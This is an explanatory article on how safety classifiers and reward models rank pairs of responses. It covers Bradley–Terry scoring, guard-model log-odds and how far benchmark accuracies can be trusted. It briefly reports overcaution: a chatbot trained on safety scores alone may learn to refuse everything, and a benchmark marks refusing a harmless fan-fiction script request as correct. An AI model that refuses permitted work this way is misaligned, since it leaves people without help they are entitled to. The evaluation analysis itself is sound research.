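# Safety Classifiers and Reward Models as Pairwise Rankers: How Far Reported Accuracies Can Be Trusted

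## What does it mean to rank two responses by safety?

Reward models and safety classifiers are machine-learning models that score text produced by another AI system, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A reward model gives a response one number for how good it is. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Developers use both as rankers, which score two responses to determine which is safer. Researchers judge a ranker by how often it scores the safer response higher, and report the result as a percentage.

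*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University paper on training chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, gives an example in which someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-organized answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is labeled "better". Here A is better for safety but B is better for helpfulness, which is why Dai and colleagues had their annotators judge the two qualities separately. Suppose a safety ranker scores the prompt with A at 1.5 and, separately, the prompt with B at −0.5. The scores are only illustrative, but the procedure is standard. The ranker has this pair right because it gives A the higher score.

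Most people would also rank that pair correctly, but other pairs are closer. The annotators for *Safe RLHF* labelled each response safe or unsafe on its own, so a pair can contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones, and the annotators still had to say which was less harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset of 166,800 comparisons from the same university, also grades the harm in unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. A ranker that can only distinguish refusals from harmful instructions will have little basis for choosing when neither response is a refusal.

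### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model learns from preference pairs, and for that it needs a rule connecting scores to labels. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians first used, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, recall, to rank sports teams. Each competitor $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats competitor $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the customary rewriting, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which lets the score $r_i$ be any number at all, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probability that $y_1$ wins is then

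$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, the refusal has strength $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and the compliant answer has strength $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The refusal therefore wins with probability $4.48/(4.48 + 0.61) \approx 0.88$, which equals $\sigma(2.0)$.

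Training adjusts the model so that the responses with the "better" label get high probabilities of winning. If $y_w$ is the labelled winner and $y_l$ the loser, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the training algorithm lowers its average over all pairs. For the pair above the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. Had the model given the two scores the other way round, the loss would have been about 2.13, and with equal scores it would have been $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss is also steeper where the order is wrong. Its slope with respect to the score gap has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.12 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.88 for the reversed one, so a mistake of this size pulls on the model about seven times as hard as a success of the same size.

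The analogy with sport is limited because a response to a prompt is typically compared only once, so nobody can estimate its strength from its record. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, so that each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model has to predict a response's strength from its text, even when no annotator has compared that response with anything. Reward models therefore need to be tested on pairs kept out of training.

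The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) rightly concludes that a single reward score is not a probability. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a training pair normally answer the same prompt. If an answer about murder scores 1.5 and an answer about tax scores 0.2, this does not show that the murder answer is safer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model also has no outcome for "equally good" and reduces every quality of a response to one number, so a safe but unhelpful response forces a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

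### From a verdict to a score

A safety classifier is trained on labels for single texts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's early and much-copied classifier, a 7-billion-parameter language model further trained on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's. Its first output token (a word or piece of a word) is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot's answer is to steal one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

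Only a classifier's assessment of responses is useful for ranking. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so a classifier that took only the prompt as input would give them identical scores.

A bare verdict is still a poor ranking score, since two responses often get the same one. But a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it might produce next, and the logits hold more information than the verdict does. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write out the usual conversion. With $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the two logits,

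$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{P(\text{safe})}{1-P(\text{safe})} = z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe", $s$, can serve as the classifier's ranking score. Suppose the advice to rob a zoo gets logits of 1.0 for "safe" and 5.0 for "unsafe", so $s = -4.0$. A second answer, which recommends an unlicensed dealer, gets 2.0 and 3.0, so $s = -1.0$. The classifier labels both answers "unsafe", but ranking by $s$ places the second above the first.

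Ranking by $P(\text{safe})$ instead of the log-odds gives the same order in theory because, as Sun and colleagues stress, any strictly increasing transformation of the score preserves the ranking. In practice, the log-odds are more reliable because probabilities near 1 can round to the same value. Liu and colleagues found that several guard models make most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. Log-odds of 9 and 12, for example, correspond to probabilities of 0.99988 and 0.999994, which both round to exactly 1 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two responses tie.

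Any method that gives each response a numerical score can be used to rank two responses, and implementations compute that score differently. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses "Yes" and "No" as verdict tokens and sums the probabilities of each one's spelling variants. LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), has no verdict token and bases its score on how well it can reconstruct a text under each label.

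Dai and colleagues' cost model belongs to both families. It gives more harmful responses higher scores, and its training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs with a classification loss on each response's own safety label. They justify the classification terms by imagining a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, fixing its cost at zero, and treating each safety label as the result of a comparison with it. If the refusal has a cost of −1.5 and the murder advice has a cost of 0.5, raising both by 2 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.13 but increases the classification loss from 0.68 to 1.05, because the refusal now lies on the harmful side of zero. The safety labels therefore give the scale a fixed origin, which the pairwise loss alone can't do.

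The preference a model learned matters at least as much as the loss used to train it. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tested two models from the Peking University group on the safety pairs in their benchmark, RewardBench. The group's cost model ordered 81.8% of the pairs correctly. Its reward model for helpfulness scored 29.4%, well below the 50% expected by chance, presumably because the more helpful answer to a harmful prompt is often the unsafe one.

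### Base models and scoring heads

Developers build a ranker from an existing language model, called the base model, either by training it further or by using its internal states as the ranker's input. The base model may or may not have been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. A language model converts text into a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and its output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a scoring head, a single row $w$, so that the score is $r = w \cdot h$. They then train the head on preference pairs, generally together with the rest of the network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 base models ranging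 from 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters.

A guard model like Llama Guard keeps its output layer. If $u_{\text{safe}}$ and $u_{\text{unsafe}}$ are that layer's rows for the two verdict tokens, the model's log-odds score is $(u_{\text{safe}} - u_{\text{unsafe}}) \cdot h$, which, like a reward model's score, is a single vector times the hidden state $h$. The two kinds of model therefore compute scores in much the same way. They differ in their training data, which has labels on pairs of texts for reward models and on single texts for guard models.

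Some rankers have no separate head at all. Lambert and colleagues also tested chat models trained by direct preference optimization, a method that fits a chat model to preference pairs without building a reward model first. The score of a response is then proportional to

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the trained model gives to the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the model before this training. (The full formula has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and drops out of any comparison.) The denominator is not optional. When Lambert and colleagues left it out, the safety accuracy of one such model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, fell by 36.5 points.

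### What rankers are for

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the ranker scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are used to train the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which compares ways of making reasoning models safer, tries this kind of reinforcement learning with a guard model's $P(\text{safe})$ as the safety part of the reward. The algorithm samples eight responses per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A guard model can also filter training data, and *ThinkSafe* uses one to discard unsafe responses before fine-tuning. Unlike the other uses, filtering needs a cut-off on a single score, so a reward model without a fixed origin is ill-suited to it. Using a safety score as the only reward is risky, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*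 (2025) warns that the chatbot may learn to refuse everything, so it adds a helpfulness score to prevent that.

### Pairwise accuracy

Take a test set of $n$ preference pairs, with $y_i^+$ the response labelled safer in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the ranker scores the labelled response higher:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s(x_i, y_i^+) > s(x_i, y_i^-) \,\big],$$

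where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The size of the gap plays no part. A ranker gets the same credit for a lead of 0.01 as for a lead of 10.

Under the strict inequality, which RewardBench follows, an exact tie counts as a failure. A common alternative in statistics gives half credit. The choice hardly matters for reward models, because their scores are long decimals that rarely match exactly, but it matters a lot for verdicts. Suppose a guard model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and out of 100 pairs it ranks 60 correctly, ranks 5 incorrectly, and gives both responses the same verdict in the other 35. Its accuracy is 60% under the strict rule and 77.5% with half credit. A broken ranker that gives every response the same score gets 0% under the strict rule, 50% with half credit, and 100% if the code mistakenly uses "greater than or equal to".

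With two responses, random scores put the labelled one first half the time, so chance is 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three wrong ones for most prompts, so chance is 25%. (A correct response that scores high enough to beat one wrong response will probably beat the others, so chance is higher than the $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, expected from three separate coin tosses.) An accuracy of 70% is therefore 20 points above chance in the first format and 45 points above it in the second, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. *RewardBench 2* also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the ranker must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gains further credit if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers.

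Even with the format fixed, an accuracy percentage is hard to interpret. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older test sets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, at 60 to 70% because of how often the annotators disagreed. A ranker that gets 65% on one of these sets may be near the best possible score. RewardBench's safety section has 740 pairs, and in 490 of them the response labelled better is a refusal, so a ranker that always preferred refusals to answers would get 66% of the pairs right. Some of the section's subsets have only 100 pairs, so a single pair changes the accuracy by a full percentage point. A published percentage depends on the ranker's skill, the size of the test, the quality of its labels and how its makers chose the pairs, and readers can't separate these effects using the percentage alone.

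## Which datasets are rankers tested on, and do the results agree?

Work on safety rankers often uses the same seven datasets of preference pairs. In three of them, paid annotators chose the more harmful of two responses, and a ranker does well if it predicts their choices. The other four are benchmarks built only for testing, and their makers used a rule or another AI model to decide which response is right.

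### Comparisons by annotators

The oldest of the seven is the harmlessness half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, usually called HH-RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers conversed with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming). At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, using their own idea of harm. The other response counts as the better one. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference and kept about 44,000. The standard split holds out 5% of these, roughly 2,200 pairs, for testing.

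The conversation then continued from the response the worker picked. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons, and the later ones follow an exchange that has already gone wrong. Many test pairs therefore don't look like a fresh question with one good and one bad answer. This seems to matter little, since Bai and colleagues found their rankers only slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later ones.

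*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reused the opening questions of Anthropic's red-team conversations, along with some from another source. Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote several answers to each question. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and labelled the answer safe only if it was clear of all of them. They then ranked the answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first release has 30,144 harmlessness comparisons and the second has 361,903.

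In the ranking stage of BeaverTails, safe answers always rank above unsafe ones, so a pair with one of each just repeats the labels from the first stage. Only the other pairs test whether a ranker can tell degrees of harm apart. In the larger release, 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so about half of all pairs would be mixed if labels were distributed at random. The real share is probably lower, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. The comparisons also overlap heavily, because the larger release has only 99,734 distinct answers, each appearing in about seven comparisons on average.

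Ji and colleagues, from the same university group, again kept harmlessness and helpfulness preferences separate in PKU-SafeRLHF. The labels in all three datasets reflect disagreements among annotators. In the larger BeaverTails release, annotators agreed on only 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

### Benchmarks

RewardBench's Safety section has five subsets. Two, with 100 pairs each, contain dangerous and offensive requests from a refusals dataset that the Allen Institute for AI was still developing. Another 136 pairs use prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a published list of questions that chatbots should refuse, and 154 use harmful prompts from XSTest. The last 250 use XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, so the right response is to answer.

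These subsets add up to 740 pairs. Two papers from November 2026, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), mistakenly swap the sizes of two sections, giving 1,431 pairs for Safety and 740 for Reasoning. In the original table of Lambert and colleagues, Reasoning has 1,431 pairs, made up of 447 mathematics pairs and six sets of 164 programming pairs. The two papers share a lead author and nearly the whole paragraph, so this is a single error that was repeated. It doesn't affect their scores, because the overall figure they report is the plain mean of the four sections. However, a margin of error for Safety computed from 1,431 pairs would be about 28% too narrow.

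*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed so that a ranker cannot pass by favouring long, well-formatted text. Its Safety part has 441 prompts, of which 157 are harmless and 284 harmful. For the harmless prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a normal answer and then, under instructions to be over-cautious, a refusal. For the harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, while an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the harmful answer. Using two models here is a little awkward, because the paper criticises older benchmarks for taking the better and the worse response from different models.

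Every response in RM-Bench exists in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 3,969 in all. In three of the nine, both responses have the same style. In another three the style favours the right response ("easy"), and in the last three it favours the wrong one ("hard"). The Safety score is the average over all nine. The November 2026 papers also wrongly describe the difficulty levels as controlling how subtle the error is.

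*RMB*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), uses requests from real users. They took red-teaming prompts from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and dropped those that a weak chatbot, an early Mistral model, already handled harmlessly. Twelve chatbots of very different quality answered the remaining 1,021. GPT-4 wrote five criteria for each prompt and scored every response on a five-point scale. Each pair consists of two responses whose scores differ, but by less than 2.5 points, which removes the most obvious contrasts. Both responses in a pair can be harmless if one handles the request better. For instance, a response to a message about self-harm should show care as well as refuse to help. This produced 7,064 pairs.

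Zhou and colleagues also arranged the responses into 1,677 lists, each with one winner and two to five losers. A ranker passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser. A ranker that scored at random would pass a list with two losers a third of the time, and longer lists less often.

The Safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 items. Malik and colleagues took the prompts from CoCoNot, an existing collection that tests whether a chatbot declines requests when it should, whereas most of the rest of the benchmark uses previously unpublished prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each response complied, using a rubric for each type of request. Each item has one response that rightly declines and three that comply. Some of the requests have little to do with danger. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model to find suspect test items and flagged six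 in this part. One is a request for the script of a *Game of Thrones* episode, and the response marked correct refuses on copyright grounds.

| Test | Who or what decides the label | Size | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | crowdworkers | about 44,000 pairs, 5% for testing | 50% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | crowdworkers, safe above unsafe by rule | 30,144 or 361,903 pairs | 50% |
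| PKU-SafeRLHF | annotators | 166,800 pairs | 50% |
| RewardBench, Safety | whether the prompt deserves a refusal | 740 pairs | 50% |
| RM-Bench, Safety | whether the prompt deserves a refusal | 441 prompts, 9 comparisons each | 50% |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | GPT-4 scores | 7,064 pairs | 50% |
| RMB, harmlessness lists | GPT-4 scores | 1,677 lists | 33% or less |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | GPT-4o with rubrics | 450 items of four responses | 25% |

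### The fall from RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues report that leading rankers score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, and they present this as evidence that the new test is harder. Part of the drop must come from the switch from two responses to four, and the size of that part can be roughly estimated.

RewardBench 2 requires a ranker to put the right response above three wrong ones. If a ranker beats a single wrong response 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would succeed on $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or 73%, of items. Its accuracy would be 17 points lower even if the prompts were no harder.

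The errors aren't independent, though, because all three comparisons involve the same right response. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular right response beats a wrong one drawn at random. If the three wrong ones are separate draws of this kind, it beats all three with probability $q^3$. Averaged over items,

$$\mathbb{E}[q^3] \;\geq\; (\mathbb{E}[q])^3 = 0.9^3 \approx 0.73,$$

since the average of a cube is never smaller than the cube of the average (for positive numbers). So 73% is a floor, and 17 points is the most that the format can cost this ranker.

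A middle estimate assumes that the scores of right and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width. If pairwise accuracy is 90%, the centres of the curves are 1.81 standard deviations apart, and the right response beats all three wrong ones in about 78% of items, a drop of 12 points. This method also gives the correct chance level, 25%, when the two curves coincide.

RMB can be used to check this arithmetic because its pairs and lists draw on the same prompts and responses. Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, got 79.5% of the harmlessness pairs and 67.4% of the lists right. The bell-curve calculation for lists with two losers predicts 68% for the lists. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, got 66.3% of the pairs and 49.7% of the lists right, and the prediction for its lists is 51%. The difference in format alone therefore seems enough to explain why both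 models scored lower on lists.

It doesn't explain the results of some chat models that Zhou and colleagues asked to judge which response is better. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on lists. These judges sometimes gave a neutral verdict on harmful material, apparently because of their own safety training, and a single neutral verdict is enough to fail a list. Two other rows of the same table look like copying errors. For each of the two sizes of the ranker Skywork-Critic, the accuracy on pairs equals the accuracy on lists to three decimals, which is very unlikely to happen twice with two different tests.

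A ranker that starts at 90% thus probably owes more than half of a 20-point fall to the format. And on safety there was hardly any fall to explain. The November 2026 table of Chen and colleagues gives first-version scores for three rankers that also appear in the RewardBench 2 results:

| Ranker | Overall, version 1 | Overall, version 2 | Safety, version 1 | Safety, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
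| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 86.2 |

All three scored between 18 and 24 points lower overall on the new test. On Safety, the Skywork model gained two points, GPT-4o's score did not change, and ArmoRM lost eight. The overall drops come from other parts of the test, especially precise instruction-following, where most of the leading rankers score below 50%.

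The Safety part of RewardBench 2 must be easier for the Skywork model than the Safety part of RewardBench. RewardBench 2 counts an item as correct only if the ranker places the right response above all three wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy can't be lower than the score. The Skywork model therefore orders at least 94.2% of the RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, against 91.9% on RewardBench. One likely reason is that refusing is the right response to every Safety item in RewardBench 2, so favoring refusals doesn't lower a ranker's score, while RewardBench has 250 pairs where favoring refusals leads to errors. The 20-point fall comes from other parts of the benchmark, so it isn't evidence that safety rankers are weaker than people thought.

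### Do the tests agree?

Several rankers have Safety or harmlessness scores on three or more of the benchmarks:

| Ranker | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB pairs | RMB lists | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.9 | 91.9 | 72.1 | 56.1 | 94.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 95.7 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 93.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.5 | 92.4 | 66.3 | 49.7 | 82.2 |
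| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89.5 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 49.9 | – |
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2 | – | 79.5 | 67.4 | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.2 | 85.5 | 71.2 | 56.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.4 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 54.3 | – |

(The GPT-4o in the RMB columns is the version of May 2024, and in the others that of August 2024. The first two columns come from Chen and colleagues, except that Starling's figure is from Lambert and colleagues and the smaller Skywork model's from Liu and colleagues.)

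Scores depend heavily on the test. ArmoRM gets 90.5% on RewardBench and 66.3% on RMB's pairs, with chance at 50% on both. This 24-point drop is larger than a change from two responses to four could cause, and it comes entirely from the choice of prompts and responses. RewardBench mostly pairs a refusal with harmful text, while RMB often pairs two middling responses. GPT-4o's score drops only five points between the same two tests.

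A developer choosing a ranker mainly needs to know which one is better, so two tests don't strictly have to agree on how accurate each ranker is. Agreement on the order is usually measured by the rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the rankers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Chen and colleagues list Safety scores on both RewardBench and RM-Bench for 18 rankers, and the rank correlation calculated from their figures is 0.41.

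Much of the disagreement is due to one ranker, SteerLM-RM-70B. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.67. Of the 18 rankers, it has the highest Safety score on RewardBench, 92.8%, and the lowest on RM-Bench, 51.2%, which is practically chance. The two tests are too similar for the model's judgement of safety to be a plausible explanation for that gap, and a fault in how someone ran the model is at least as likely.

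That figure is still modest, given how much the two tests have in common. RM-Bench's harmful prompts come from XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and the Allen Institute's refusals, and its harmless ones come from XSTest. RewardBench's Safety section draws on the same sources. The tests differ mainly in who wrote the responses and in what style. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it picks a response, ranks sixteenth of 18 on RewardBench Safety, with 77.8%, but seventh on RM-Bench, with 91.3%.

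RMB and RewardBench agree even less. ArmoRM scores higher than Starling on RewardBench but 13 points lower on RMB's pairs. Across the six reward models in the table above that have scores on both tests, the rank correlation is about −0.1. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, and a larger group might show some agreement.

Accuracy also varies widely across RMB's 12 harmlessness scenarios, which a single figure doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues found that rankers do fairly well on non-violent crime and on specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. All the leading rankers were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual topics, some scored above 70% and others below chance. A benchmark with a different mix of topics would rank the same models differently, even if it were otherwise identical.

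The picture is better for RMB and PKU-SafeRLHF. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper of October 2026 on training rankers that write out their judgements, tested six models of about seven billion parameters on both:

| Judge | RMB pairs | RMB lists | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 80.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.4 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.4 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
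| RRM-7B | 69.0 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5 | 45.3 | 56.8 |

The six models rank in nearly the same order on RMB's pairs and on PKU-SafeRLHF, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The results may agree because both tests contain many pairs that differ only in degree. The models' scores are also far apart, which makes agreement more likely. Among the top four, where the choice would be difficult, a different model ranks first on each test, and a different model ranks third.

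Malik and colleagues compared the overall scores of more than 100 rankers on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores correlated less closely for outside developers' models than for models the team had trained itself. The team suspects that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version over time. If so, some of the high scores on that version reflect this tuning, and any new test will look harder at first partly for the same reason.

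A true cross-dataset test would train a ranker on one safety dataset and test it on pairs that other people built in a different way. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes close. It tests a ranker on Safe RLHF comparisons and on pairs derived from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, another collection with safety labels. The new ranker wins by a wide margin. However, the algorithm that generated the BeaverTails and WildGuardMix pairs also supplied the ranker's training signal, and the paper says the experiment does not aim to show generalisation to pairs made by a different process.

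Even scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. The *Configurable Reward Model* paper keeps only the Safe RLHF pairs in which one response was preferred for being safer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 of the 441 Safety prompts in RM-Bench as sample cases from which a judge improves its own instructions, and tests on the other 341. ArmoRM's Safety score on RewardBench is 92.2% in the original table by Lambert and colleagues but 90.5% in Chen and colleagues' table, a difference of about 13 pairs. Many models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard differ by about that much.

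### Reward models and chat models as judges

A general chat model can rank responses without special training if it is prompted to compare them or rate each one. Whether it beats a reward model depends on the benchmark.

In mid-2025, reward models led on the Safety part of RewardBench 2. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters (version 0.2 of the Gemma-based one above) scored 96.9%, and INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.4%. The best chat model was Gemini 2.5 Flash at 90.9%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90.3%, Claude Opus 4 at 89.5% and GPT-4.1 at 87.3%. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each chat model and reported the better result, so the comparison if anything favors the chat models. The gap between the Skywork model and GPT-4.1 equals 43 of the 450 items. These figures are historical, since all of these chat models have successors.

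On RMB the order was different. GPT-4o got 81.4% of the harmlessness pairs right, ahead of the best reward model, Starling, at 79.5%. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, another chat model, came third with 78.9%, and the smaller Skywork model scored 75.9%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because GPT-4, a closely related model, supplied RMB's labels. That can't explain why the Qwen model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.4%) also scored higher than the smaller Skywork model.

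A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of test require different abilities. In RewardBench 2, the ranker has to know which requests conventionally call for a refusal, and training on preference pairs teaches such conventions well. A chat model might find nothing wrong with a piece of *Game of Thrones* fan fiction and lose the point because the expected answer is a refusal. In RMB, convention often doesn't determine which response is better, and a broad understanding of the request helps more. None of the work described here tests this explanation directly, and chat models often give neutral verdicts, which complicates any comparison.

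The newest Safety scores, from November 2026, are for rankers that write their own criteria before they choose. STEP-GRM, the eight-billion-parameter model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, scores 87.7% on RewardBench's Safety section and 93.9% on RM-Bench's. The model in *RightDiff*, which is the same size, scores 86.0% and 92.4%. Writing criteria does not guarantee good results on safety, however. RubricARM and RubricARROW, two other rankers of this type and size, score 59.3% and 63.8% on RewardBench Safety, below the 66% that a ranker would get by always preferring the refusal.

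STEP-GRM has the highest RM-Bench Safety score in the same table, but the table omits Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had reached a higher score, 95.7%, two years earlier in Liu and colleagues' results. On RewardBench Safety, STEP-GRM is also behind several reward models from 2024. STEP-GRM was designed to do well across all subjects, and it does lead the table on that measure. The three chat models in the table, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, also date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how a reward model of late 2026 compares with a chat model of the same age.

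## Does a good safety classifier make a good ranker?

A safety classifier can label single responses, rank responses pooled across many prompts, or compare two responses to the same prompt, and it can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. A content filter labels single responses, so it needs a threshold that separates safe scores from unsafe ones. AUROC measures the pooled ranking, as the chance that a randomly drawn safe response outscores a randomly drawn unsafe one. Pairwise accuracy counts only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N depends on.

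Suppose a classifier gives the safe and unsafe responses to one prompt safety scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and those to another prompt 0.3 and 0.2. The safe response scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares each safe response with both unsafe ones, and in one of these four comparisons the safe response at 0.3 scores below the unsafe response at 0.5, so AUROC is 75%. No single threshold labels all four responses correctly, because any threshold that accepts the safe response at 0.3 also accepts the unsafe response at 0.5. The best possible result is three out of four, which a threshold of 0.55 achieves.

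### Scores that depend on the prompt

In this example, the second prompt lowers both scores by 0.3. Real guard models' scores also shift with the prompt. In their study of guard-model calibration, Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single space, which can't be harmful, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge it. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one. *Safety Reconstructed* also measured how much the prompt affects verdicts on responses, and found that the verdict changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard.

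A shift that affects both responses equally cancels out within a pair, but it blurs the pooled order. The bell-curve model from the previous section shows by how much. Let safe and unsafe scores for one prompt differ by 1.81 standard deviations on average, which gives 90% pairwise accuracy, and add a random shift for each prompt with a standard deviation of $\tau$:

$$\text{pairwise} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.81}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.81}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.81}{2\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right),$$

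where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 1$ the three values are 90%, 82% and 74%. Without any shift they are 90%, 90% and 82%, so even then labelling is harder than choosing between two responses.

Prompt shifts can also make a classifier look better than it is. The WildGuardMix test set has 1,725 items, of which 754 have harmful prompts and 285 have unsafe responses. If every unsafe response follows a harmful prompt, a classifier that identified harmful prompts perfectly but ignored the responses would reach an AUROC of about 84%. This is because 971 of the 1,440 safe responses follow harmless prompts, and the other 469 tie with the unsafe responses, which counts as half credit. The classifier still couldn't rank paired responses, because they share a prompt and would get the same score.

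### Good order, bad threshold

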